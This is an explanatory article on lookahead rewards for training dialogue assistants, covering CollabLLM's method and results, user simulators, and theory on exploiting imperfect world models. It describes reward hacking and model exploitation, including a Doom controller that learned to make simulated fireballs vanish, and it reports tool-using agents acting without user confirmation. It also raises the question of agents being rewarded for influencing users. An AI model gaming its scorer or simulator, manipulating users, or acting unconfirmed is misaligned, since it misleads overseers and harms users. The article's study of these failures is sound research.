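# Lookahead rewards: scoring an AI's action by simulated futures, and the incentives this creates

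## What is a lookahead reward?

A lookahead reward is a training signal that scores a single action by an AI system according to its simulated consequences. A model simulates several possible futures after the action, a scoring rule grades each one, and the average grade becomes the reward. Researchers have used lookahead rewards to train chatbots to ask about missing details, give emotional support, or help people write documents.

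Lookahead rewards are attractive because the benefits of some good actions appear only later. A clarifying question contains no answer, and an honest warning may annoy the user, so a grader who looks only at the next message will tend to mark both down. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half left out critical information. The seven language models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of such queries. The researchers partly blame training that rewards direct answers and so penalises clarifying questions.

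### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system is called the agent, and everything it interacts with, including people, is its environment. At each step, the agent receives some information about the situation and takes an action, and the environment changes. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and an action is usually one whole reply.

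A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply.

A reward is a number attached to a step, high if things went well and low if they went badly. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of time. Designers often discount it by multiplying later rewards by a factor below one for each step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways events could go, weighted by their probabilities.

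Returns arrive late and cover many actions at once. If a ten-turn conversation ends with a satisfied user, we can't tell from the return alone which of the ten replies deserves the credit. To work that out, we would need each action's value. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines this value, Q^π(s, a), as the expected return if the agent starts in situation s, takes action a, and then follows the policy π. A lookahead reward is a way to estimate this value, since it can't be looked up.

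### The formula and its four parts

In symbols, the lookahead reward is

r(h, a) = E[S(h, a, f)]

Here h is the history so far and a is the action being scored. The letter f is one possible future, which the trainer samples from a model M of the counterpart, the person or agent the AI is interacting with. The scorer S is a rule that turns the history, action and future into a number. E is the average over futures. The trainer can't average over every future, so they sample a handful and take the mean of the scores. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defined this quantity for conversations as the "Multiturn-aware Reward", and Zhang and colleagues compute a closely related quantity for each clarifying question.

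One sampled future is called a rollout. The word comes from backgammon, where a player can estimate how good a position is by playing it out to the end many times, rolling the dice anew each time.

The formula leaves a designer four things to choose.

In dialogue work, the model M is usually a user simulator, a language model that produces the replies a user might give, often with a hidden goal. A user simulator is one kind of world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. In experiments reported in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training over several simulated turns consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like.

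A simulated future includes the agent's later moves as well as the counterpart's replies, and the **continuation policy** chooses the agent's later moves. Zhang and colleagues use a separate, stronger language model for this instead of the agent as it currently stands. Before training starts, the stronger model is given the details the user left out and proposes questions for each stage of the dialogue, and a simulated user answers them. The results form a graph of possible dialogues, and the futures are paths through that graph. This avoids running a simulator during training. It also means that a question is rewarded for what a well-informed questioner would do afterwards, which may be more than the agent itself would manage.

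The **window** is the number of future turns that a rollout covers before scoring. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried windows of one, two and three turns for emotional-support chatbots, and two worked best. One turn can miss an effect that takes time to show in the user, while three add more noise from whatever else happens later. When they rewarded only the change from one turn to the next, the simulated users' average score after training fell from 79.1 to 75.4. They measured this with the same simulator they trained on, so the figures are evidence about the best window for that simulator, and only indirectly about people.

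The scorer S may be a test (such as whether a program runs), a comparison with a known answer, or another language model acting as judge. Zhang and colleagues score how well the final answer covers what the user wanted and subtract a fixed penalty for every turn taken. They add a bonus to this lookahead term for details that the question uncovers immediately. Bo and colleagues take the score from the simulator, which tracks the emotional and cognitive state of its imaginary user. The reward is the improvement in that state over the window. The simulator is therefore both their model and their scorer, so an error in one is likely to be an error in the other.

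### An example: answer now, or ask first?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to recommend a laptop without giving a budget or purpose. The assistant can name a laptop immediately, or it can ask about the budget and purpose. The trainer simulates three futures from each reply and scores each future between 0 and 1.

| Action | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Lookahead reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
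| Answer at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ask a question first | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When the assistant answers at once, the outcome depends on luck. In the first future, the simulated user happens to want the kind of machine the assistant named. In the second, the user can afford only half the price and gives up. In the third, the user corrects the assistant and gets a tolerable recommendation after some irritation. Asking a question first never turns out as well as the lucky guess, because it takes an extra turn, but it never turns out badly. Asking has the higher average score across the simulated futures, so it earns the higher reward, and training makes the assistant more likely to ask in similar situations.

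A grader who saw only the first reply could easily have reached the opposite verdict, because one reply recommends a laptop and the other recommends nothing.

Three futures is a small sample, though. The scores for the immediate answer vary so much that the 0.2 gap between the two averages is slightly smaller than its standard error, about 0.22, so a fresh set of rollouts could well reverse the ranking. These random errors tend to cancel over thousands of training examples, which is why designers can use small samples.

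### When the reward is exact

Suppose the model gives every reply the same probability as the real counterpart would, the window reaches the end of the interaction, and the scorer returns exactly what the designer cares about. Then the average over simulated futures equals the average over real ones, and r(h, a) equals Q^π(h, a), the action's true value under the continuation policy π. Simulation itself introduces no error. If a lookahead reward is misleading, the cause must be one of the four parts or how the trainer optimises the reward.

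The laptop example can go wrong through each part in turn:

- If the simulated users are too easy-going and accept whatever the assistant names, all three immediate answers might score 0.9, and guessing would beat asking.
- If the continuation policy ignores the user's reply to the question, asking wastes a turn and gains nothing.
- If the window closes before the assistant has made its recommendation, the question gets no credit for the better laptop.
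- If the scorer charges 0.25 for the extra turn, the question drops from 0.7 to 0.45 and loses.

The continuation policy differs a little from the other three because it has no single correct setting. Q^π is the value of an action *given* how the agent will behave afterwards, so asking a question may correctly be assigned a low value for a clumsy assistant and a high value for a skilled one.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that the gap between a policy's simulated return and its real return is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the model's worst error and the other to the scorer's. Their proof assumes an environment that changes smoothly and without randomness. This hardly describes a conversation, so the division into two sources of error carries over better than the formula does. They also showed that random scoring errors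 that average to zero make training noisier without pushing it in a wrong direction, and that more rollouts reduce the noise. More rollouts do not remove systematic bias, such as a scorer always giving a little extra to confident-sounding answers.

A lookahead reward already accounts for later turns, so when optimising, it is natural to credit each action with only its own lookahead reward. If a trainer instead treats it as an ordinary reward and adds up the lookahead rewards of all the turns, the end of a ten-turn conversation would count up to ten times. If scores are positive, the agent could then raise its total by making conversations longer, so it would learn the wrong behaviour even if every individual reward were exact.

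### Real returns, planning and reasoning steps

Several familiar techniques look much like a lookahead reward, and it is easy to run them together.

One is the return that a developer observes in the real world. The developer learns how a conversation with a real user went, but cannot send that user back to the third turn in the same mood to try a different reply. This is easy with a simulator. Bo and colleagues restore their simulated user to its state at a given turn and run the conversation forward from each of several candidate replies, so differences in the outcomes are evidence about the replies. However, the simulated outcomes are only predictions.

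Not every reward that uses simulation is a lookahead reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on complete conversations with a frozen user simulator and bases the rewards on the outcome of the task. It does not branch off at a particular reply to measure what that reply contributed. Bo and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of simulated turns for each, and got better results by scoring individual replies. They argue that giving every reply in a conversation the same credit hides what each one contributed.

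Planning also uses rollouts, but it runs them when the agent has to act, while a lookahead reward uses them during training. A planner simulates the consequences of its options, picks the best, and simulates again at the next step. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tried both uses of the same predictions in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. Their agent proposed four actions at each step. A world model predicted the immediate result of each, and a second network estimated the chance of eventual success from there, so the simulation covered one step and a learned estimate replaced the rest. When the agent consulted these predictions while playing, it completed 66.4% of the games, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among its four proposals. When they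 used the predictions only to train the policy, which then played without them, its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%.

So most of the benefit remained after the world model was removed. Presumably, mistakes learned from the model would remain too. A developer who finds a fault in a planner's model can fix the next decision by replacing the model, but a policy trained against a faulty model keeps the resulting behavior until someone retrains it.

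The methods most similar to lookahead rewards score individual steps in written solutions to math problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a language model, separate from the agent being trained, finish the solution eight times from a given step. In one version, the step's score is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's own current policy to generate the completions, and averages the results to estimate how promising each point in a solution is. In *VinePPO*'s tests, the usual alternative, a network that learns to predict success, barely beat chance at ranking possible next steps.

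The formula is nearly the same as for dialogue, but nobody replies to a half-finished proof. The next state is just the text so far with more text added, so the trainer knows the environment exactly. This let Kazemnejad and colleagues show that their estimate is unbiased no matter how few rollouts they take. The remaining problems lie mostly with the scorer, which can, for example, reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

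In a conversation, a model of the user generates part of each simulated future. Will the agent find replies that work only on the simulated user? Will it steer towards futures that the scorer rates highly, whether or not they are good? Could it gain by altering the process that produces the reward, including the data used to train the simulator and the scorer? And since the score depends on what the user says and does next, does the agent acquire a reason to influence the user?

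## How is a lookahead reward used to train a dialogue assistant, and what does it gain?

Wu and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech built CollabLLM, the most detailed example of a dialogue assistant trained this way. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, and tried to train it to find out what the user wants before answering.

### Why rewards for single replies favour immediate answers

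Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach chatbots which replies to prefer. People compare two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this model scores highly. Each comparison covers only one turn, so it tends to miss what a reply makes possible later in the conversation.

In an example from CollabLLM's coding task, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The untrained model immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The user objects, and the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors, then writes a program that passes every test.

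Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. A judge model that rated helpfulness gave a higher score to the code, which looked more complete. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When they added terms for efficiency and interactivity, the question scored slightly higher than the code. It scored much higher only when they simulated later turns, especially when they looked two or three turns ahead.

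Adding up single-reply scores over a conversation would not solve the problem. An assistant could write a good introduction and a good conclusion for an article, earn a high score for each, and leave the user with two pieces that don't fit together.

### From a candidate reply to a reward

Every training task comes with a reference solution: a published article, a programming problem with tests, or a math problem with a known answer. Each turn of a training conversation follows this procedure.

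1. The assistant proposes several candidate replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each candidate, a user simulator writes the user's next message, the assistant replies, and the two continue for a fixed number of turns.
3. A scorer grades the resulting conversation, including everything before the candidate reply.
4. The trainer repeats steps 2 and 3 three times per candidate and averages the scores.
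5. A learning algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give the higher-scoring replies.

The simulator is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a long prompt that Wu and colleagues print in full for document writing. The prompt contains the conversation so far and the reference document, which the assistant never sees. The instructions are to play a human user with a consistent personality, to save effort by making vague requests at first, and to include occasional misspellings and wrong dates. A simulated user who knows little about the subject may overlook the assistant's errors. Before each message, the simulator notes the assistant's current solution and considers how it differs from the goal. It ends the chat when it judges that the goal has been reached or that the assistant can't help further.

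Asking questions earns unusually high reward in this set-up because the simulated user has a definite goal, deliberately holds back details and can look up the answers to most questions about them. A real user may have already given all the relevant details, or may not know what they want.

Two algorithms train the model on these scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of replies to the same conversation. It raises the probability of the higher-scoring reply relative to the lower-scoring one, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. Standard DPO uses only the order of the two replies, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores themselves. If a reply the model writes earns more than the predicted reward, PPO makes similar replies more likely. It also limits the size of each update,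 so one noisy batch can't change the model much.

Wu and colleagues trained four versions. One uses supervised fine-tuning to imitate the winning replies, and another applies DPO to ready-made pairs of replies ("Offline DPO"). The data for both came from 500 simulated conversations per task in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, played the assistant. The other two versions, PPO and "Online DPO", continue training from these, but the model being trained now writes the assistant's turns in the simulated futures, so it replaces GPT-4o as the continuation policy.

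In the document-editing data, the winning replies had an average reward of 0.312 and the losing ones 0.246. Part of that gap would appear even if all the candidates were equally good, because noise in the scores would still rank some replies above others.

### The reward in full

The score of one simulated future has three terms:

S = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

For task success, the scorer extracts the final document, program or answer from the conversation and compares it with the reference or runs the tests. The second term is a penalty for how much the user has to read and write, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and math, and the total is capped at 1. The last term is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

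Suppose an assistant asks the user to clarify a math problem and then solves it, in a 1,200-token conversation that the judge rates 0.8. The score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2. If the assistant instead guesses what the user meant and gets the answer wrong, in an 800-token conversation that the judge rates 0.5, the score is 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1.

The length penalty for a math conversation reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens, well below the untrained model's average of 3,400, and any tokens beyond the cap add no further penalty. Interactivity can add as much to the score as a correct answer does, so the choice of reward terms matters a good deal for what the assistant learns.

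Rating a whole conversation is also harder than rating one reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that standard human preference datasets mostly contain single exchanges, or conversations that differ only in the last turn. They added 31,000 pairs of conversations in which one of the two assistants gave deliberately worse replies over several turns, and trained a scorer on the enlarged dataset. They then used the scorer to choose an assistant's replies. A stronger model rated the resulting conversations above those produced with a scorer trained without the extra pairs.

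### How far ahead to look

Wu and colleagues compared windows (w) of zero, one, two and three turns on document editing. With w = 0, the scorer applies the same three terms to the reply alone. They also tested two other immediate rewards, one for helpfulness and one for task success. The lookahead versions produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than the immediate rewards, and longer windows generally did better.

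The comparison with w = 0 is the paper's best evidence that looking ahead helps, because it keeps the scoring terms the same and changes only whether the future is simulated.

CollabLLM looks only two turns ahead to save computation. Simulating three futures of two turns each takes up to six exchanges for every candidate reply, and a third turn would raise that to nine. The training conversations averaged about five turns, so the simulations for an early reply usually end before the work is finished, and the reply is scored on a draft.

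### Results with simulated users

The three tests use 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 programming problems, and 200 math problems from the hardest level of a standard collection. GPT-4o-mini again simulates the user. The baselines are the untrained model and the same model with a prompt to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to be proactive | Online DPO |
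|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Documents: tokens (thousands) | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Code: tokens (thousands) | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Math: accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Math: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Math: tokens (thousands) | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

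BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, here the original article. It shows whether the assistant drew out what was in the simulator's hidden document, but it is a poor measure of quality, since an excellent draft in different words would score badly. The prompt alone, which needs no training, gained 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for Online DPO.

Interactivity rose much more, but the measure is close to one of the things the training rewarded. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives its top mark to an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions". A score of 92 confirms that the training produced the intended style, but not that users benefit from it.

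Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the best baseline. This figure is the average of the relative gains over the proactive prompt. The largest gain, 32% on math, was a rise from 12.5% to 16.5% of problems solved. No algorithm was best on every task. PPO beat Online DPO on documents (38.5) and code (14.0%) but scored only 13.0% on math.

An outside reproduction found smaller gains. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the Offline DPO version of CollabLLM's official code to a different small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. BLEU rose from 32.2 to 33.1, which is within the variation between runs, math accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and conversations became slightly shorter. In the original work, Offline DPO had raised Llama's BLEU from 32.2 to 36.4 and its math accuracy from 11.0% to 15.5%. Gemma had less room to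 improve at math because it started out far better, but the two models had the same starting BLEU score. The reproduction did not cover the online versions, which were stronger on most measures in the original.

### Results with people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, story or personal statement, made some notes, and then wrote the piece with either the untrained model, the proactively prompted model or CollabLLM. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated the assistant from 1 to 10 every three turns, and rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale at the end.

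Users gave their CollabLLM documents an average rating of 8.50, and 56.9% rated them "very good" (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The difference is 17.6 percentage points, so the claim in the published summary that CollabLLM "increases user satisfaction by 17.6%" seems to refer to this difference in document quality ratings. Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the proactive prompt. As the conversation went on, ratings of CollabLLM rose while ratings of the untrained model fell.

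The average ratings differ less. In their account for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the best baseline on each measure. CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher for document quality and 0.14 points higher for the interaction, on a ten-point scale, and took 129 seconds less. The time saving looks like the most useful result because it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

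Some features of the study suited an assistant that asks questions. The instructions told participants to share their notes gradually rather than all at once, much as the simulator's prompt calls for vague requests at first. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so an assistant could not show that it was able to finish the job in two. The study is good evidence about people who hold details back, but less so about those who explain what they want at the start.

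Even so, one participant complained that CollabLLM "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". A user of the proactive prompt also complained of hearing the same questions repeatedly. Users of the untrained model had the opposite problem, and one said that it agreed with practically everything.

A later Berkeley experiment with 283 people casts doubt on CollabLLM's simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* followed the CollabLLM study's writing protocol but showed participants two assistants' replies side by side at every turn. An assistant trained with a language model prompted to play the user, as in CollabLLM, won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, no better than chance. An assistant trained instead with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

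This is not an exact replication, because the researchers used a smaller model and rewarded whole conversations instead of giving each reply a lookahead reward. Choosing between two replies at every turn also means judging each reply on its own, which may undervalue a good question. But both trained assistants faced the same conditions, so the difference between them must come from the simulator. Developers who copy CollabLLM's method would benefit from replacing its simulator first. One alternative is *HumanLM* (2026), which trains simulators to match the state of mind behind a user's reply as well as its wording.

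### Does the assistant learn when to ask?

An assistant can raise its score by asking more clarifying questions everywhere, or by learning to recognise when one is needed. To find out which had happened, Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. Some of the questions are ambiguous. For example, after a story in which a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The assistant should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer it otherwise.

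| Model | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Answered when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44 | 95.60 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.26 | 90.40 |
| CollabLLM | 52.84 | 72.32 |

Training made the model ask questions more often in both situations. Needless questions nearly tripled, from 9.6% to 27.7% of clear cases. But the increase was larger where a question was appropriate, so the model also became better at telling the cases apart. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d′, which separates it from the overall tendency to ask. On the figures above, d′ rose from about 0.32 to 0.66, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. CollabLLM therefore distinguished the cases about as well as GPT-4o, but was much more likely to ask.

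Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous questions are. CollabLLM makes the right choice more often overall than the untrained model if more than about a third of questions are ambiguous, and less often if fewer are. Over half of the real queries that Zhang and colleagues analysed lacked critical information, which favours CollabLLM. The calculation assumes that a needless question is as bad as a wrong guess. A needless question may be worse than a wrong guess in a casual chat, but it is better when the assistant is about to delete someone's files.

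The test shows that training a model with a deliberately vague user gives it a habit of asking questions, which carries over to users who have been clear. The test did not measure whether CollabLLM's questions were good, or whether it would stop asking once it had an answer.

Later systems deal with this habit more directly. CollabLLM penalizes length, but even a very short question can require the user to search through old paperwork. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes effort. Its agents lose 0.1 for a question the simulated user can't answer and 0.5 for one that requires extra work from the user. They also train on a mixture of vague and precise requests, so that asking is sometimes a mistake. On a task of finding which parts of a program to change, an agent trained on task success alone kept users' effort low in 42% of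 sessions, about the same as before training. With the extra rewards for low effort and for respecting users' preferences, the figure was 76%, and task success was almost identical. The trained agents asked mainly when the request was vague.

The clearest benefit to people so far comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details of a picture's description from an assistant and rewarded it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to reproduce a reference image with the help of the trained or the untrained assistant. The trained assistant produced closer matches, and participants using it answered 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. However, its questions and their answers were longer.

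In this study, both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the lower number of questions must mean that participants felt satisfied sooner, not that the assistant had learned when to stop. In simulation, when Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide when to stop, the assistants asked too few questions and recovered less of the missing detail. Like Sun and colleagues, the researchers reward the outcome of a whole conversation, so their results support training with simulated users in general more than scoring each reply by its own simulated futures.

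### What about safety?

Wu and colleagues report no safety tests of CollabLLM. Their appendices mention only a plan to do a "thorough safety assessment" before releasing the models. On the project's website, under the heading "Safer", they quote a single participant, who said the assistant had explained why it couldn't help. Nobody in these experiments checked whether the training made the assistant more likely to flatter users, press them towards a particular choice or comply with harmful requests.

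Training with simulated users can have unwanted effects. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained tool-using agents with simulated users who describe their needs incompletely. After training, the researchers observed agents acting without the user's confirmation, and they warn that this could harm people in real use.

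## What happens when an agent is optimised against an imperfect model?

Training an assistant on simulated users is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a model of its environment, either alongside the real environment or in place of it. Most of the evidence about what goes wrong comes from video games and simulated robots, where researchers can easily compare a model's predictions with what happens.

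### Learning inside a model

A typical method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the trainer records what follows each action.
2. The trainer fits a world model to these records.
3. The current policy acts inside the world model, which produces rollouts.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy to raise its return on the rollouts, and the new policy goes back to step 1.

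People train an agent in a world model mainly because it then needs less experience in its actual environment. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) taught a simulated robot called Ant to run using 300,000 steps in that environment. A leading method without a world model needed 3 million steps to do as well.

CollabLLM's training includes steps 3 and 4 but not steps 1 and 2, because it doesn't update the user simulator with real users' replies to the new assistant.

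### Why the errors don't average out

A world model will overrate some actions and underrate others. If the trainer picked actions at random, these errors would tend to cancel. But training picks the actions with the highest simulated scores, and an action can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose an assistant can choose among ten replies that are all really worth 0.5, and the simulator's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score among the ten will average about 0.65. With a thousand replies, it will average about 0.82, though the reply that gets it is still worth only 0.5. So a more thorough search finds larger errors. As with a biased scorer, running more rollouts doesn't help, because the simulator's error on a given reply is the same every time.

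In this example the agent loses nothing, since all the replies are equally good. It loses when an overrated reply displaces a better one.

Training also takes the policy into situations the model has little data on. Janner and colleagues trained a world model on one policy's experience, then kept changing the policy without updating the model. The model's error grew as the new policy moved away from the old one, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

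Returning to step 1 is therefore an important safeguard, because without it the trainer corrects neither overrated nor underrated actions. If the model overrates an action, the agent will try it in the real environment and do badly, and the next version of the model can learn from the failure. If the model underrates an action, the agent stops trying it, so that error may never be corrected even when the trainer does return to step 1.

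The scorer can be wrong too, but errors in the world model may be harder to remove. Timor and colleagues measured the effect of adding training data in a small artificial environment. Ten times as much data cut the scorer's error roughly ninefold, but the world model's by only about a fifth. They point out that a world model has to predict a whole situation, while a scorer predicts a single number. A user simulator faces the same difficulty because it has to produce an entire reply, though the size of the gap will differ.

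Errors in the world model can also build up over time. Timor and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between simulated and real returns. In this bound, a scoring error counts once at each step, but an error in predicting what happens next can also put the agent in the wrong situation for every later step. The bound held in all 525 artificial test cases they checked, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap, so worst-case formulas of this kind are a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

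### The monsters that never fired

The best-known early demonstration, in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They used these recordings to train a network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

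In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the simulated game with a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game, where random play scores 210.

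| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness and made the simulated game harder. Up to a point, controllers trained at higher temperatures did better in the real game.

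A developer who chose the temperature by its simulated score would have picked 0.10 and ended up with an agent slightly worse than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber could avoid this because they had the real game to test on.

### Reversed rankings

The formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, is based on this kind of reversal. Take two models of how an environment behaves, T and T′, and keep the reward the same in both. Write J_T(π) for the expected return of policy π when events follow T. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

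J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real environment and T′ is the world model, then π is the better policy in reality, but π′ gets the higher simulated return.

In the earlier laptop example, answering at once had a lookahead reward of 0.5 and asking a question first had 0.7. All the simulated users answered the question. Suppose 40% of real users ignore it, and those conversations score 0.1. Asking would then score an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 with real users, which is less than the 0.5 for answering at once. Training on the lookahead reward would still teach the assistant to ask, leaving real users slightly worse off.

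The ranking reverses once more than a third of users ignore the question. If fewer do, the simulator still overrates asking, but asking is the right choice. Under this definition, an error matters only if it changes which policy scores highest, so overrating every policy by 0.2 would be harmless.

### Almost every imperfect model is exploitable

The paper's main theorem shows that such reversals are very hard to avoid. It applies to any set of policies that contains a policy and every slight variation on it, such as asking a question 51% or 52% of the time instead of 50%. On such a set, a world model either ranks every pair of policies correctly, gives every policy the same return, or reverses the order of at least one pair.

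The theorem shows that a model that ranks policies differently from reality must put some worse policy ahead of a better one. This isn't true by definition, since the model's only mistakes could conceivably have been harmless ones, where it rates policies as equally good when one is really better.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the simulated return but lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. To avoid this, every small change must move the simulated and real returns in the same direction. The proof shows that if this holds even in a small region of policies, the model must rank all policies correctly.

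A reversal can easily arise. Suppose that only 20% of users ignore the laptop question. Asking is then worth 0.58 in reality, 0.08 more than answering at once, while the simulated gain is still 0.2. Suppose also that some users request a birthday message, and that asking first gains 0.1 there, both in the simulation and in reality. The simulator now scores the right action higher for both types of request.

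But an assistant might start asking about laptops 10 percentage points more often and about birthday messages 15 points less often. For one request of each type, its simulated return then rises by 0.10 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.005, while its real return falls by 0.15 × 0.1 − 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.007.

Training would not lead to this mistake if the assistant is free to ask every time. It would learn to ask about both requests, which is also the best policy in reality. So a model can be exploitable without any agent exploiting it. The error matters when the assistant has to make a trade-off. If it could ask only one question across the two requests, training would favour the laptop question, although the birthday question helps more.

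The problem remains even if training is limited to good policies. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. For a finite list of policies, the researchers found no simple condition that guarantees a safe imperfect model. The results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and the researchers acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice.

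### The relation to reward hacking

The definition of model exploitation copies the definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues (2022), which keeps the environment fixed and compares two reward functions. The reward functions are hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders.

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking by constructing a new reward for the real environment. This reward adds points for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one and subtracts points for whatever it does less often. The worse policy therefore scores higher under this reward, just as it did in the faulty model.

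Improving the world model can prevent model exploitation, but it can't repair a bad scorer. Suppose the designer wants an assistant to be accurate, but the scorer gives a point for every flattering reply, whatever the user says next. Even a perfect user simulator would not fix this, because the score does not depend on what happens after the reply.

### How far ahead is it safe to simulate?

Since some reversals are almost inevitable, the researchers also looked for conditions that rule out large ones. They call two models ε-exploitable if there is a pair of policies that the models rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. They then proved that no such pair exists if the agent's effective horizon is at most

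H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, so with γ = 0.9 it is 10. The model's worst error, δ, is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event, across all situations and actions. The formula assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and that the scorer is correct.

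A few values show how quickly the safe horizon shrinks:

| Worst model error (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The last row corresponds to the laptop example, where every simulated user answers a question that 40% of real users ignore. Even if the designer accepts reversals as large as the maximum reward for one turn (ε = 1), the guarantee covers fewer than three turns.

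A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), so doubling the horizon requires a model with a quarter of the error.

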